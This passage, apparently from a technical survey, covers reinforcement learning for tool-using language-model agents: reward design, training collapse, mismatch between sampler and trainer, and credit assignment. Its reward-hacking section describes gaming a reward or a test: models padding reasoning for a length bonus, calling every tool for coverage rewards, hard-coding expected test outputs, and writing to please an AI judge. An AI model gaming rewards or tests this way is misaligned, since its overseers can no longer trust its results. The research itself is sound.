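With the format reward, the average fell in four of the 12 settings, although Jin and colleagues call the improvement consistent. The three largest gains all came from base models, which are worse at following instructions about format. The format reward also shrank PPO's lead over GRPO on the 7B base model from 0.081 to 0.014. GRPO's poor result with that model in *Search-R1* may therefore be due as much to the reward as to the algorithm.

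A second addition, a retrieval reward, did not help. It added 0.1 when the final answer was wrong but the format was valid and a retrieved passage contained the right answer. The average fell in three of four settings, by as much as 0.049, and rose by 0.003 in the other. Jin and colleagues conclude that the outcome reward already teaches the model to write good queries. Another possible reason is that only failed attempts can receive the bonus, so it narrows the reward gap between failure and success. They also gave the bonus to the whole attempt rather than to the search that found the passage.

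### Scoring the call itself

If the training data includes the correct call for each step, a program can score the call directly. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, cut dialogues into single steps, gave the model the earlier dialogue as a prompt, and compared its calls with the recorded ones. Valid format earns 1, and correctness earns between −3 and 3:

$$R_{\text{correct}} = 6\cdot\frac{r_{\text{name}} + r_{\text{param}} + r_{\text{value}}}{S_{\max}} - 3.$$

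Here $r_{\text{name}}$ measures the overlap between the tools the model called and the correct ones (the number in both sets divided by the number in either). The term $r_{\text{param}}$ measures the same overlap for the argument names of each call, $r_{\text{value}}$ counts the arguments with the right value, and $S_{\max}$ is the highest possible total.

Suppose the correct step is one flight search with an origin, a destination and a date, so $S_{\max} = 1 + 1 + 3 = 5$. A call with the wrong date scores 4 out of 5, which gives a reward of 1.8. A call with no date scores 3.67, which gives a reward of 1.4. A call to an unrelated tool with unrelated arguments gets a reward of −3.

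Qian and colleagues trained on 4,000 examples and tested on BFCL. The figures are overall accuracy in percent, and both reinforcement learning columns start from the untrained model:

| Model | Untrained | Fine-tuning on the same data | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.4 | 40.7 | 38.3 | 46.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.0 | 42.0 | 51.2 | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0 | 36.5 | 46.7 | 58.4 |
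| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.1 | 44.2 | 43.0 | 44.1 |

GRPO clearly beat imitation on the Qwen models but only matched it on Llama. On API-Bank, a test with 73 tools, training raised the 7B model's score only from 62.5% to 64.7%.

To test whether partial credit mattered, Qian and colleagues also tried a reward that gives credit only when the whole set of calls matches exactly. The BFCL score fell from 46.2% to 36.7% for Qwen-1.5B and from 44.1% to 36.0% for Llama, but only from 53.0% to 51.4% for Qwen-3B. Qwen-1.5B wrote ordinary calls almost as well as before, but its accuracy in recognising that no available tool fits fell from 56.4% to 12.2%. Llama wrote worse calls, but its ability to decline hardly changed, so partial credit apparently helps different models in different ways.

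The balance between the two rewards matters too. Shrinking the correctness range to between −1 and 1, with the format reward unchanged, lowered the scores of three models by 1.2 to 6.7 points. GRPO's normalisation removes the overall scale of the reward, so the drop must come from format's larger share. Starting with more weight on format and switching abruptly to correctness after 30 steps was worse still. A gradual shift raised the scores of two of the three models, by 0.8 and 2.8 points, and slightly lowered the third's.

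In *AWPO*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) later applied the ToolRL method to newer Qwen3 models. Accuracy on BFCL's multi-turn tasks rose from 8.6% to 15.5% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 33.0% to 36.0% for an 8-billion-parameter one. It fell from 48.0% to 41.6% for a 4-billion-parameter model, which had the highest starting score of the three. Much of ToolRL's original gain may therefore reflect how weak the starting models were.

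Matching calls against a record does not score the model's written reasoning, so Lin and colleagues had another language model judge it from 0 to 1. Simply adding this score to the rule-based reward improved little on ordinary GRPO. Their method, AWPO, gives the judge's score more weight when the rule-based rewards in a group barely differ. It drops the score once the group's rule-based reward has peaked, or if the judge's scores would dominate the signal.

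AWPO raised the 4-billion model's multi-turn score to 52.1%. Replacing this weighting with the plain sum gave a score of 48.1%, about the same as with no training. But removing a separate feature, extra weight on questions of medium difficulty, lowered AWPO's score to 44.6%, so the judge accounts for only part of the gain.

### Charging for calls

An outcome reward gives the model some reason to use tools sensibly. When Jin and colleagues trained an agent with a search engine that returned random noise, the agent stopped searching. With a weak keyword-based engine, it searched often. But if one search is enough, an attempt that makes five earns the same reward, even though each extra call takes time and may cost money.

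OTC (2025), short for "optimal tool calls", rewards both correct answers and fewer tool calls, with a target taken from the model's own attempts. According to *CARE-PO* (2026), this target is the smallest number of calls in any correct attempt in the group, so it changes with the policy. One lucky guess without a search can set the target to zero, and attempts that used tools to check the answer then count as wasteful.

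The evidence on OTC conflicts. A survey, *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), describes it as cutting redundant calls without reducing accuracy. *ToolSciVer* (2026), which trains models to check scientific claims against figures and tables, found that adding OTC's efficiency term raised accuracy by 4.2 and 5.1 points on two benchmarks. Calls per question fell from 1.05 to 0.74, and response length halved. However, the test prompt encouraged tool use, which left more waste to remove.

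*AdaTIR* (2026) found the opposite on maths problems. OTC's code is not public, so the researchers ran their own method on OTC's benchmarks with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. OTC consistently lowered accuracy in their comparison, in one case by 14.2%. Their method, which adjusts the penalty to the problem's difficulty, made 44.4% fewer calls than the baseline on the 2024 AIME and scored 6.6 points higher. But they allowed at most one call per attempt, which is a poor test of a method for trimming long chains of calls because the model could make fewer calls only by not using the tool at all.

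Timing may explain some of the disagreement. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a strong penalty early in training can teach a model to avoid tools before it has learned what they are good for. *CARE-PO* warns that an efficiency reward can also make all the scores in a group equal, which leaves GRPO with no gradient. This could happen if the penalty for a correct attempt's calls cancelled the reward for its answer.

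### How a small bonus can ruin training

A bonus can also do harm by making rewards differ when they should be equal. Models with a code interpreter often reason in text for a long time and run code only to check the final calculation. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, a paper mainly about whether tools let models solve new problems, wanted the model to run code earlier and use it to explore. They first tried a bonus. Each correct attempt that used code received

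$$R_i = 1 + \delta\cdot\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{p_i - \mathrm{mean}(p)}{\mathrm{std}(p)},\, -c,\, c\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the position of the first code call, $\delta$ is negative, and the average is over the correct attempts with code. The bonus looks harmless, since it is small and goes only to correct answers. The training reward collapsed.

To see why, take four attempts at one question, all correct, with $\delta = -0.1$ and $c$ too large to matter:

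| First code call | Reward without bonus | Advantage | Reward with bonus | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 1.13 | +1.34 |
| Token 2,000 | 1 | 0 | 1.04 | +0.45 |
| Token 3,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.96 | −0.45 |
| Token 4,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.87 | −1.34 |

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the 1 that every attempt earned for being correct and leaves only the bonus. It then divides by the standard deviation, which is 0.1, making the bonus ten times larger. A smaller bonus doesn't help, because with $\delta = -0.001$ the advantages would be the same. Two of the four correct answers become less likely, and the last one gets a heavier penalty than the −1 a wrong answer would get in a group with two successes and two failures.

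One wrong answer in the group prevents this. If the fourth attempt fails, the advantages are +0.84, +0.57, +0.29 and −1.70, so every correct answer still has a positive advantage. The problem occurs in groups where every attempt succeeds, and these become more common as the model improves. A filter that drops groups with identical rewards wouldn't remove them, because the bonus makes the rewards differ. Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, would keep the advantages in the all-correct group between −0.13 and +0.13 but would still penalise half the correct answers.

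Lin and Xu solved the problem by leaving the reward alone and changing the advantage instead. Their method, Advantage Shaping Policy Optimization (ASPO), first computes the advantage from correctness only. For each correct attempt with code, it then adds a bounded adjustment:

$$A_i = A_{\text{correct},i} + \mathrm{clip}\left(\delta\cdot\frac{p_i - \mathrm{mean}(p)}{\mathrm{mean}(L)},\ -kA_{\text{correct},i},\ kA_{\text{correct},i}\right),$$

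where $L$ is the length of a response. They tried $k = 0.7$ and $k = 0.9$. Since $k$ is below 1, a late code call can reduce the credit for a correct answer but never turn it into a penalty. In the group with one failure, each correct attempt starts at +0.58, and with $k = 0.7$ it must end up between +0.17 and +0.98. When all four attempts are correct, $A_{\text{correct}}$ is 0, so the adjustment is 0 too.

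With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the 2025 AIME, ASPO moved the first code call from about token 4,000 to token 1,000. The average number of code rounds rose from 1.3 to 3.3, and nearly every response used code. On one hard problem, the median number of calls over 16 attempts rose from 2 to 13, and a quarter of the attempts made more than 20. Accuracy did not change, so the extra calls would be waste by OTC's standard. The experiment shows that ASPO can steer behaviour without destabilising training, but it gives no evidence that earlier code is better.

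### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning more reward without doing the task better. In a clear case from ToolRL, Qian and colleagues tried to encourage deeper reasoning with a bonus that grew with the length of the model's reasoning, up to a target of 512. The reasoning generally got longer, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model's BFCL score fell from 46.2% to 33.2%, and its accuracy at recognising that no tool fits fell from 56.4% to 4.5%. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's BFCL score fell by four points, while Llama's rose by one.

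Rewards for tool use have a similar weakness. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) pays the model for covering the calls in a reference solution. On its own, this reward favours calling everything in sight, since each extra call might match something and none costs anything. The repair is a penalty,

$$R_{\text{efficiency}} = -\alpha\cdot\frac{\max(0,\, n - B)}{B},$$

where $n$ is the number of calls, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $B$ is a budget based on the length of the reference solution, with some slack. Up to the budget, calls are free. When the right response is to call nothing, the model earns 1 for making no calls and 0 otherwise. Unlike OTC's target, this budget doesn't move with the policy, but it requires a reference solution for every task.

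A flat bonus for using a tool encourages calls that are valid but useless. *ToolVision* (2026) trains models to use image tools. Before reinforcement learning, it measures how often the model answers each question correctly with and without tools. During training, it gives the bonus only on questions where tools helped.

A model can sometimes use tools wastefully even when the reward doesn't encourage it. Wu and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter *Search-R1* model searched much more often than theirs on Natural Questions, with similar accuracy (51.0% against 52.1%), and sometimes searched when it already had enough information. They describe excessive calls as reward hacking. But *Search-R1*'s reward neither credits nor penalises searching, so the extra searches were not a way to earn more reward.

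To fix this, they trained a model on a mix of factual and mathematical questions, with both a search engine and a Python interpreter available. The model learned to use only search on the factual questions and only code on the mathematical ones. The two models also differ in algorithm, reward and amount of data, so the comparison doesn't show that the mix of questions alone was responsible.

Tests and judges can be gamed as well. A coding agent can pass a test by recognising its inputs and returning the expected outputs, and when a judge scores a model's reasoning, the model can learn to write whatever earns a high score. AWPO's cap on the judge's influence limits the damage from the judge's errors but doesn't make them harder to exploit. Reading the model's outputs is a basic safeguard. Lin and Xu inspected many ASPO responses by hand and found none that inserted meaningless code early to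 earn the adjustment.

### Dense and sparse rewards in travel planning

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* compares rewards on a longer task, TravelPlanner, in which an agent uses six tools to search a local database of flights, hotels, restaurants and so on, then writes an itinerary. Besides the reward, the study varies the model size, the training data, the algorithm and the reliability of the tools.

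An itinerary must obey commonsense rules, such as not inventing hotels or repeating restaurants, and meet the user's own constraints, such as a budget. For each of these two groups, one score gives the share of rules satisfied, and another is 1 only if the plan satisfies all of them. The plan succeeds if it satisfies every rule in both groups. The study builds four rewards from these scores:

- The dense reward adds up all the scores, including the partial ones.
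- The semi-sparse reward adds the two all-or-nothing scores and a point for overall success.
- The sparse reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise.
- The staged reward is dense for two passes through the data, semi-sparse for two, and sparse for the last.

The table gives success rates on 1,000 test tasks and average accuracy on the seven *Search-R1* question sets, which test whether the skills carry over. All figures are percentages.

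| Training | Travel, 1.5B | Travel, 3B | Travel, 7B | Questions, 1.5B | Questions, 3B | Questions, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 6.9 | 12.2 | 19.7 | 11.5 | 30.7 | 41.9 |
| + dense | 33.1 | 47.0 | 62.8 | 24.3 | 31.6 | 36.7 |
| + semi-sparse | 30.1 | 48.2 | 58.9 | 25.6 | 34.2 | 42.9 |
| + sparse | 33.8 | 46.6 | 60.9 | 21.8 | 31.6 | 38.7 |
| + staged | 34.9 | 49.9 | 57.0 | 16.9 | 35.0 | 41.1 |

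Reinforcement learning greatly improved performance whichever reward it used. On this one task, the 7B student did far better than the model that wrote its fine-tuning examples, which succeeded on only 21.1% of the validation tasks. Larger models also did better than smaller ones with every reward.

The differences between rewards are much smaller. The researchers conclude that small models need staged rewards, that the 7B model does best with the dense one, and that a sparse reward alone is not enough. But the sparse reward scored only 1.1 to 3.3 points below the best reward at every model size, and it beat two of the others at 7B. With 1,000 test tasks, sampling error alone is about 1.5 points on each score, and scores also vary between training runs. The results are stronger evidence that a sparse reward can work, once fine-tuning has made some successes possible, than that any particular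 other reward is better.

On questions outside travel planning, the 7B model trained with the dense reward scored 5.2 points below its fine-tuned starting point. The researchers think the dense reward made the model overfit to travel planning. The reward's density can't be the whole explanation, because the sparse reward also lowered the score, by 3.2 points. The dense reward more than doubled the 1.5B model's score.

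### Data, algorithms and unreliable tools

The experiments on training set size used the 3B model and the staged reward. Increasing the number of tasks from 100 to 1,000 raised success from 37.5% to 49.9%. Another 1,000 tasks added only 0.9 points and lowered accuracy on the outside questions from 35.0% to 32.2%. The researchers call 1,000 tasks a "sweet spot". They kept the number of updates roughly constant, so longer training doesn't explain the drop. But accuracy on the outside questions barely changed between 100 and 500 tasks, and the case for a peak at 1,000 rests on single scores.

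Task difficulty had a clearer effect. Training on 1,000 easy tasks gave a 45.3% success rate, compared with 41.1% for medium tasks, 25.9% for hard tasks, and 49.9% for a mixture. When every task is hard, the agent almost never succeeds, so most attempts earn little reward and the agent learns little from them. Easy tasks provide plenty of successes but no practice at meeting several constraints at once.

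The study also compared GRPO with DAPO and with ARPO, which starts extra branches of an attempt at points where the model becomes uncertain. All three used the looser upper clip and no KL penalty, so DAPO differed mainly in filtering out uninformative groups.

| Algorithm | Success, 1.5B | Success, 3B | Success, 7B | GPU hours, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.1 | 48.2 | 62.8 | 368 |
| DAPO | 36.9 | 45.6 | 58.4 | 390 |
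| ARPO | 37.5 | 47.5 | 58.3 | 547 |

The researchers infer that stronger models have less need for elaborate exploration. However, the 7B runs used a dense reward, while the smaller models used the semi-sparse one. A dense reward gives different scores to different failed attempts, so fewer groups have identical scores and DAPO's filter removes fewer groups. The change of reward could therefore explain part of the pattern.

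The researchers acknowledge that they mostly changed one factor at a time, tested no model larger than 7B parameters, and checked transfer only on question answering. Their rewards are specific to travel planning, and another language model has to convert each itinerary into structured data before the rules can score it.

TravelPlanner's local database is also more reliable than most real services. To imitate unreliable tools, the researchers made random tool calls return an error message while training the 3B model, then tested it with working tools. Failure rates of up to 5% had little effect. At 10%, training was slower and more erratic, and the final success rate was clearly lower, probably because the agent completed fewer plans and so had fewer successes to learn from.

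## Why training over many turns becomes unstable

Reinforcement learning for tool use often goes well for a while and then collapses, even when the tools work correctly. The gradient spikes, accuracy drops, and the model may stop writing valid tool calls. At least three problems can cause this. Unfamiliar tool output can make the model's own text increasingly erratic. Training can narrow the model's reasoning to a few stock phrases. Finally, the attempts in a batch can come from a slightly different policy than the one the trainer is updating. These problems have overlapping symptoms, so a remedy can suppress them without removing the cause.

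### How tool output leads to erratic text

*SimpleTIR* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter base model to solve maths problems with Python, using GRPO and masking the interpreter's output. Training was smooth when each attempt was a single response, but with several turns the gradient spiked repeatedly and performance collapsed.

They blame the instability on tokens that the model itself gave a very low probability. An interpreter's output can be very different from the text the model was pretrained on, and reading it makes the model's next choices more random. In one attempt they examined token by token, the first turn consisted of likely tokens, unlikely ones appeared in the second and third turns, and the fourth was nonsense. Masking doesn't prevent this, because the model still reads the output. Each unlikely token it writes becomes part of the input for the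 next one, so the drift grows from turn to turn.

*Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (Bai, Min and colleagues, 2025) also reports that these shifts build up as the model uses tools more often. The evidence is suggestive, but attempts with several turns are also longer than single responses, so comparing the two doesn't separate the effect of unfamiliar output from that of length.

To explain the spikes, Xue and colleagues work out how strongly one token pulls on the model's logits $z_t$, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. If the model wrote token $c$ at position $t$, the size of the gradient is

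$$\|\nabla_{z_t} J\| = \frac{m_t}{\sum_j m_j}\cdot\rho_t\cdot g_t\cdot|\hat{A}|\cdot\sqrt{1 - 2P(c) + \sum_v P(v)^2}.$$

- The fraction is the observation mask divided by the number of tokens the model wrote. It is zero for tool output.
- $\rho_t$ is the importance ratio.
- $g_t$ is 0 if clipping has removed the token's gradient and 1 otherwise.
- $|\hat{A}|$ is the size of the attempt's advantage.
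- The square root depends on the probabilities $P(v)$ of all the tokens the model could have written. If $c$ had a probability of 0.99, the root is about 0.01. If $c$ had almost none and another token had 0.99, it is about 1.4.

An unlikely token therefore produces a gradient on the logits about a hundred times as large as a near-certain one does. The square root can keep the gradient high but can't make it explode, because it never exceeds $\sqrt{2}$, whereas the importance ratio has no upper limit.

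Suppose a token had a probability of one in a million when the model wrote it, and updates on other attempts have since raised this to one in ten thousand, a ratio of 100. If the attempt succeeded and its advantage is +1, PPO's clip caps the product of ratio and advantage at 1.2, so the token's gradient is zero. If the attempt failed and its advantage is −1, the unclipped product is −100 and the clipped one is −1.2. PPO takes the minimum, −100, so the token's gradient is weighted a hundred times as heavily as it would have been at first. The token's probability should come back down, but a step this large also disturbs other things the model has learned.

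Erratic text causes a second problem. If an attempt goes well for three turns and fails in the fourth, GRPO penalises all four. Xue and colleagues argue that this teaches the model to avoid long interactions and answer in one turn.

### Dropping attempts with a void turn

*SimpleTIR* addresses this instability by leaving an entire attempt out of the loss if it contains a *void turn*, which is a turn with neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. The model may have stopped halfway through a program, for example, or repeated itself until it ran out of space. Void turns are rare in successful attempts, so this removes few successes.

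The table shows accuracy in percent. The ablated runs were unstable, so their figures are the best scores they reached within 1,000 training steps.

| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain multi-turn training | 20.8 | 73.1 |
| Ignore the least likely tokens | 23.3 | 72.8 |
| Ignore tokens with the highest ratios | 26.3 | 75.0 |
| Stop at a void turn, but still train on the attempt | 26.1 | 77.3 |
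| Drop attempts with a void turn | 50.5 | 88.4 |

Training without tools reached 22.1% on AIME 2024, so plain multi-turn training lost the benefit of having an interpreter, and the filter restored it. The two token filters helped surprisingly little, given that they directly target the quantities in the formula. Xue and colleagues say the thresholds are hard to tune and these filters still penalise good early turns. Better thresholds might have narrowed the gap.

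Dropping attempts keeps the text that results from the drift from distorting the update, but it doesn't stop the drift, because the interpreter's output is as unfamiliar as before. It also means the model never gets a penalty for a void turn. *Guided by Trajectories* (2026) objects to filtering in general, arguing that poor tool-use trajectories are informative negative examples, and proposes repairing them instead. Its criticism is of methods that select synthetic training examples, but it applies here too.

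The fourth row of the table partly addresses this. That run kept the failed attempts as negative examples and did far worse. However, it penalised everything in them, including the sound early turns. Penalising only the void turn might preserve the useful information, but this requires a way to assign credit to individual turns.

Bai and colleagues kept every attempt in the training data. They ran code only when the model had written a complete, well-formed block, and they masked the interpreter's output. They removed the entropy bonus that some algorithms use, since more randomness makes the feedback noisier, and raised the limit on tool calls from two to four during training. Their maths model slightly outperformed ToRL's on average (52.4% against 50.5%), so dropping attempts isn't always necessary. But they started from a model specialised in maths and allowed few calls, which probably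 left less room for drift.

Fine-tuning on tool-use examples before reinforcement learning comes closer to fixing the underlying problem, because it makes tool output familiar to the model. Xue and colleagues accept that this improves stability but avoid it because it may limit the strategies the model discovers. They also warn that void turns may not be a useful signal in other tasks. A customer service agent, for instance, may be right to spend a turn asking a question.

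### The echo trap

A model can also collapse without any strange tool output. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small models on simple games and found that varied reasoning gave way to fixed phrases, a collapse they call the *echo trap*. When a line of reasoning happens to earn a reward, training makes it more likely, so the next batch contains more of it. Eventually the attempts differ too little for training to find anything better.

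In one of the games, the model chose between two options with names such as "Teacher" and "Engineer", which hint at how risky each option is. Early in training, the model discussed what the names might mean, but later it gave nearly the same response every time. Each round of this game takes a single turn, so the echo trap can also occur without long interactions, although Wang and colleagues present it as a problem of multi-turn training.

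A drop in the spread of rewards among attempts at the same task can warn that training is about to collapse. In PPO training on FrozenLake, the spread fell sharply at step 40, and the average reward collapsed at around step 90. The gradient also spiked at around step 90, and runs rarely recovered after such a spike. On Sokoban, the spread and the average fell together near step 10, so the spread gave no warning. The spread also shrinks when a model masters a task, so a small spread doesn't always indicate trouble.

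Their main remedy is to measure the spread of rewards for each task and train only on the tasks with the largest spread. With PPO on FrozenLake, keeping the top 75% of tasks delayed collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping the top 50% prevented it during the run. The filtering helped GRPO less. The full method, StarPO-S, keeps only the top 25% and also adopts two of *DAPO*'s changes, removing the KL penalty and raising the upper clipping limit.

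### Reasoning that ignores the question

Entropy seems a natural way to detect repetition, but Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, show that it can miss an important case. A model may phrase its reasoning in many different ways while writing much the same thing whatever the question. They call this *template collapse*. If $X$ is the input and $Z$ the reasoning, the total variety of the reasoning splits into two parts:

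$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z\mid X).$$

Entropy monitoring usually measures $H(Z\mid X)$, the variety among responses to one input. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much the reasoning depends on the input, and it can fall to zero while $H(Z\mid X)$ stays high.

To estimate how much a model's reasoning depends on its input, researchers compute the probability of each piece of reasoning under every prompt in the batch. If the reasoning is most probable under the prompt that produced it, it depends on the input. With 64 prompts, generic reasoning would match the right prompt by chance 1.6% of the time. In their training runs, this measure fell well before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high.

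The mutual information score is a useful but rough warning sign. Its best version had a correlation of 0.39 with the success rate, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy. In one Sokoban experiment, keeping only the best and worst attempts at each puzzle raised the success rate from 12.9% to 16.8% but lowered the score from 0.83 to 0.20.

Wang and colleagues attribute template collapse to a weak training signal. When all attempts at a task earn similar rewards, its rewards contribute almost nothing to the gradient. The KL penalty and the entropy bonus remain just as strong, so they dominate the update, and neither depends on the question. Measurements of the gradient fit this account. It can't fully explain collapse in systems that use neither term, although random noise in the rewards could have a similar effect.

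They also trained four models on Sokoban, each on a different quarter of the puzzles ranked by reward spread. From the largest spread to the smallest, success rates were 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0%. This shows that the model learns little from tasks with little spread, which is expected with any policy-gradient method, whether or not templates are involved.

### What filtering by reward spread discards

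With GRPO, dropping tasks whose attempts all earn the same reward, as *DAPO* does, loses no useful signal. But the filter also drops tasks whose rewards differ only slightly, and it drops the hardest tasks whenever every attempt fails. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that aggressive filtering may narrow exploration.

On Sokoban, each batch originally contained eight puzzles with 16 attempts each. The filter kept an average of 51 of these 128 attempts and raised success from 12.9% to 23.6%, though the system still had to generate all 128. Batches of 128 puzzles with one attempt each also reached 23.6% without a filter. Using 32 puzzles with four attempts each and a filter gave 27.4%. Two unfiltered runs with the original mix scored 12.9% and 15.6%, so differences of a few points may be noise.

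The filter lowered success by five points in one set-up with GRPO on FrozenLake. The ice is slippery, so moves sometimes go wrong by chance, which gives every task a similar spread of rewards. The filter then discards tasks more or less at random. In another test, the filter's advantage disappeared once at least 80% of the environment's behaviour was random. The same problem could affect tools whose replies vary, such as simulated customers, because a large spread of rewards may then reflect luck more than anything the model could learn.

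*Escaping the Echo Trap* (Du, Xue and colleagues) offers another explanation for repetition, based on models that reflect on their own answers over several turns. It attributes the repetition to imprecise credit assignment, which rewards the model for copying its earlier reflections. If this explanation is right, selecting better tasks addresses the repetition but not its cause.

### When the training data comes from a different policy

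PPO and GRPO assume that the trainer has the correct probability for each token at the time the model generated it. In practice, one program, built for speed, generates the attempts, and another trains the model. Their arithmetic differs slightly, so they can give the same token different probabilities even when they run exactly the same model. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that the average difference is small but can reach 1.0 for a few extreme tokens, which means one program gives the token a probability of about 1 and the other about 0.

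*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates this numerical difference from other sources of mismatch:

| Source | Example | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling settings | The sampler excludes unlikely tokens, so it draws a token half the time but records a probability of 0.45 | Record the probability it really used |
| Token boundaries | The model writes "un" and "able", but the trainer reads "unable" as one token | Pass on the original tokens |
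| Arithmetic | The two programs round numbers differently | Match the programs or reweight the tokens |
| Old weights | The model has changed since the attempt began | Update the sampler more often or reweight the tokens |

The corrections in the first two rows, such as *GLM-5*'s practice of passing the original tokens through, remove the cause and discard nothing. *FP8-RL* (2026) lists several ways to reduce the arithmetic differences, including making both programs calculate in exactly the same order and using FP16, which rounds more finely than the usual BF16. For models that send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, the trainer can reuse the sampler's choices.

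The remaining option is to reweight. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ratios that are easy to confuse. PPO's importance ratio $\rho_t$ measures how far the trainer's own probability has moved during the updates. The mismatch ratio compares the two programs before any update:

$$k_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y_t\mid h_t;\theta_{\text{old}})}{\pi_{\text{infer}}(y_t\mid h_t;\theta_{\text{old}})}.$$

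Truncated importance sampling multiplies each token's loss by $k_t$, up to a cap. If the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.001 and the trainer gives it 0.01, $k_t$ is 10, but with a cap of 2 the token's loss is only doubled. The cap prevents a few tokens from dominating but leaves part of the error uncorrected. A stricter variant drops unreliable tokens or whole sequences, so it loses some training data.

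Even without a cap, $k_t$ corrects only the choice of the next token, not the probability of the text before it. Small differences at each token can compound over a long attempt. If the trainer gave every token a probability 0.1% higher than the sampler did, a 10,000-token attempt would be about 22,000 times as likely under the trainer. Real errors partly cancel, but long attempts are still more exposed to this problem.

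Training on data from old weights is a particular problem for tool use, because the model may be updated several times during a run with dozens of calls. In *RAGEN*, agents learned faster and generalised better when each batch was used for one update rather than five or ten. Lanchantin and colleagues found that DPO training on single-response maths problems still worked when the responses came from a copy of the model up to 100 steps old, so interactive tasks may need fresher data than single-response tasks.

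The best correction also depends on the source of the mismatch. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* cites another team's experiments with a token-level correction called score centering. It worked best by itself when the sampler used lower-precision weights, but when the sampler's weights were up to 64 steps old, it fell behind unless importance sampling was added.

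### Averaging over turns and taking smaller steps

*Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agents via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (Li, Elmahdy et al., 2025) examines a PPO run that failed on a search task. Between steps 250 and 300, the critic's advantages began to swing widely and the share of valid searches dropped. The gradient then exploded and the success rate collapsed. Just before the collapse, most of the tokens outside the clipping range were formatting symbols that carry little meaning but are needed to run a search, such as the angle brackets around a query.

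Their method, SORL, makes two changes to PPO. The first gives all $n$ tokens in a turn the same importance ratio, the geometric mean of their individual ratios:

$$\rho_{\text{turn}} = \Big(\prod_{t\,\in\,\text{turn}}\rho_t\Big)^{1/n}.$$

If one bracket in a 200-token turn has a ratio of 100 and the other tokens have a ratio of 1, the geometric mean gives the turn a ratio of only 1.02. *Turn-PPO*, which multiplies the ratios without taking the root, would give 100. The geometric mean therefore addresses the uncapped ratios that Xue and colleagues identified. It reduced the size of the gradient by several orders of magnitude, but occasional spikes and sharp drops in performance remained.

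The second change shrinks the update when a batch looks out of date. Let $C$ be the part of the gradient that clipping removes. SORL divides the rest of the gradient by the size of $C$ or by 1, whichever is larger. If $C$ has a size of 20, the rest of the gradient shrinks to a twentieth. This keeps every attempt in the batch but also reduces the influence of the good ones.

Clipping never removes a token from a failed attempt if the token's probability has risen, so the most dangerous tokens don't count towards $C$. The safeguard responds to them only if the batch also contains many clipped tokens. However, Li and colleagues found that $C$ and the full gradient tended to grow together.

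SORL stayed stable in search experiments where ordinary PPO collapsed, including a harder test with four updates per batch. Limiting the size of the gradient, a standard precaution, only delayed PPO's collapse. The second change also stabilised GRPO. Both results are averages over three runs, which is better evidence than most of this research offers. However, the search tasks allowed at most three turns, so the results are weak evidence about agents that make fifty calls.

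On medical questions, most of SORL's benefit came from being able to keep training. After half a pass through the data, its PPO version averaged 45.1% and *Search-R1*'s PPO averaged 44.6%. After a full pass, SORL's version reached 53.9%, while the best *Search-R1* model saved during that pass scored 46.1%.

### Changing the optimiser

The optimiser is the rule that turns a gradient into a change in the model's weights. Most training uses Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately. Muon instead treats a layer's weights as one matrix. If the gradient matrix factorises as $G = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ holds the strength of each direction, Muon's idealised step is

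$$\Delta W = -\eta\, U V^\top.$$

Dropping $\Sigma$ makes every direction equally strong. The step then changes the layer's output by at most $\eta$ times the size of its input, however large the gradient was. This limits the damage from a spike, but a bad gradient can still send the step in the wrong direction.

*Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (Ruan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents that fix software bugs, using models with 2 and 4 billion parameters. Each agent tries a bug once, and training continues while other attempts are still running. The paper's recipe combines Muon with truncated importance sampling, capped at 2, and small penalties for long responses and tool errors. It reached higher success rates than simpler recipes using either Muon or Adam, and success rates fell during training in several of the Adam runs.

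The experiments don't fully support the paper's title. Success rates were measured on the training tasks, and the main curves show selected runs, usually the longest available for each set-up. The full recipe also changes several things besides the optimiser. It beat a simpler recipe that already used Muon, so the other changes together seem to matter too. Without the length penalty, which of two ways to average the loss worked better depended on the random seed. This suggests that single runs can't reliably show which part of a recipe keeps training stable.

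## Credit assignment among tool calls

One bad tool call can make an attempt fail, and plain GRPO then penalises the good calls in that attempt too. Credit assignment means working out which calls were responsible for the result, so that training can treat good and bad calls differently.

### Credit as a difference

The credit for an action $a$ is the expected result after taking it, minus the expected result after a stated alternative $a'$ from the same state $s$:

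$$C(a, a') = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s, a] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid s, a'].$$

The state includes anything in the environment that affects what happens next, even if the model can't read it. As Zhang points out, an action's credit also depends on which policy continues after it, how many more turns that policy gets and how the result is scored.

An invented example makes this concrete. The question is where the architect of a certain library was born, and the right answer is York. The model tries eight times and succeeds four times. This is one of the failures:

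| Turn | What the model does | Chance of success afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Reads the question | 0.5 | – |
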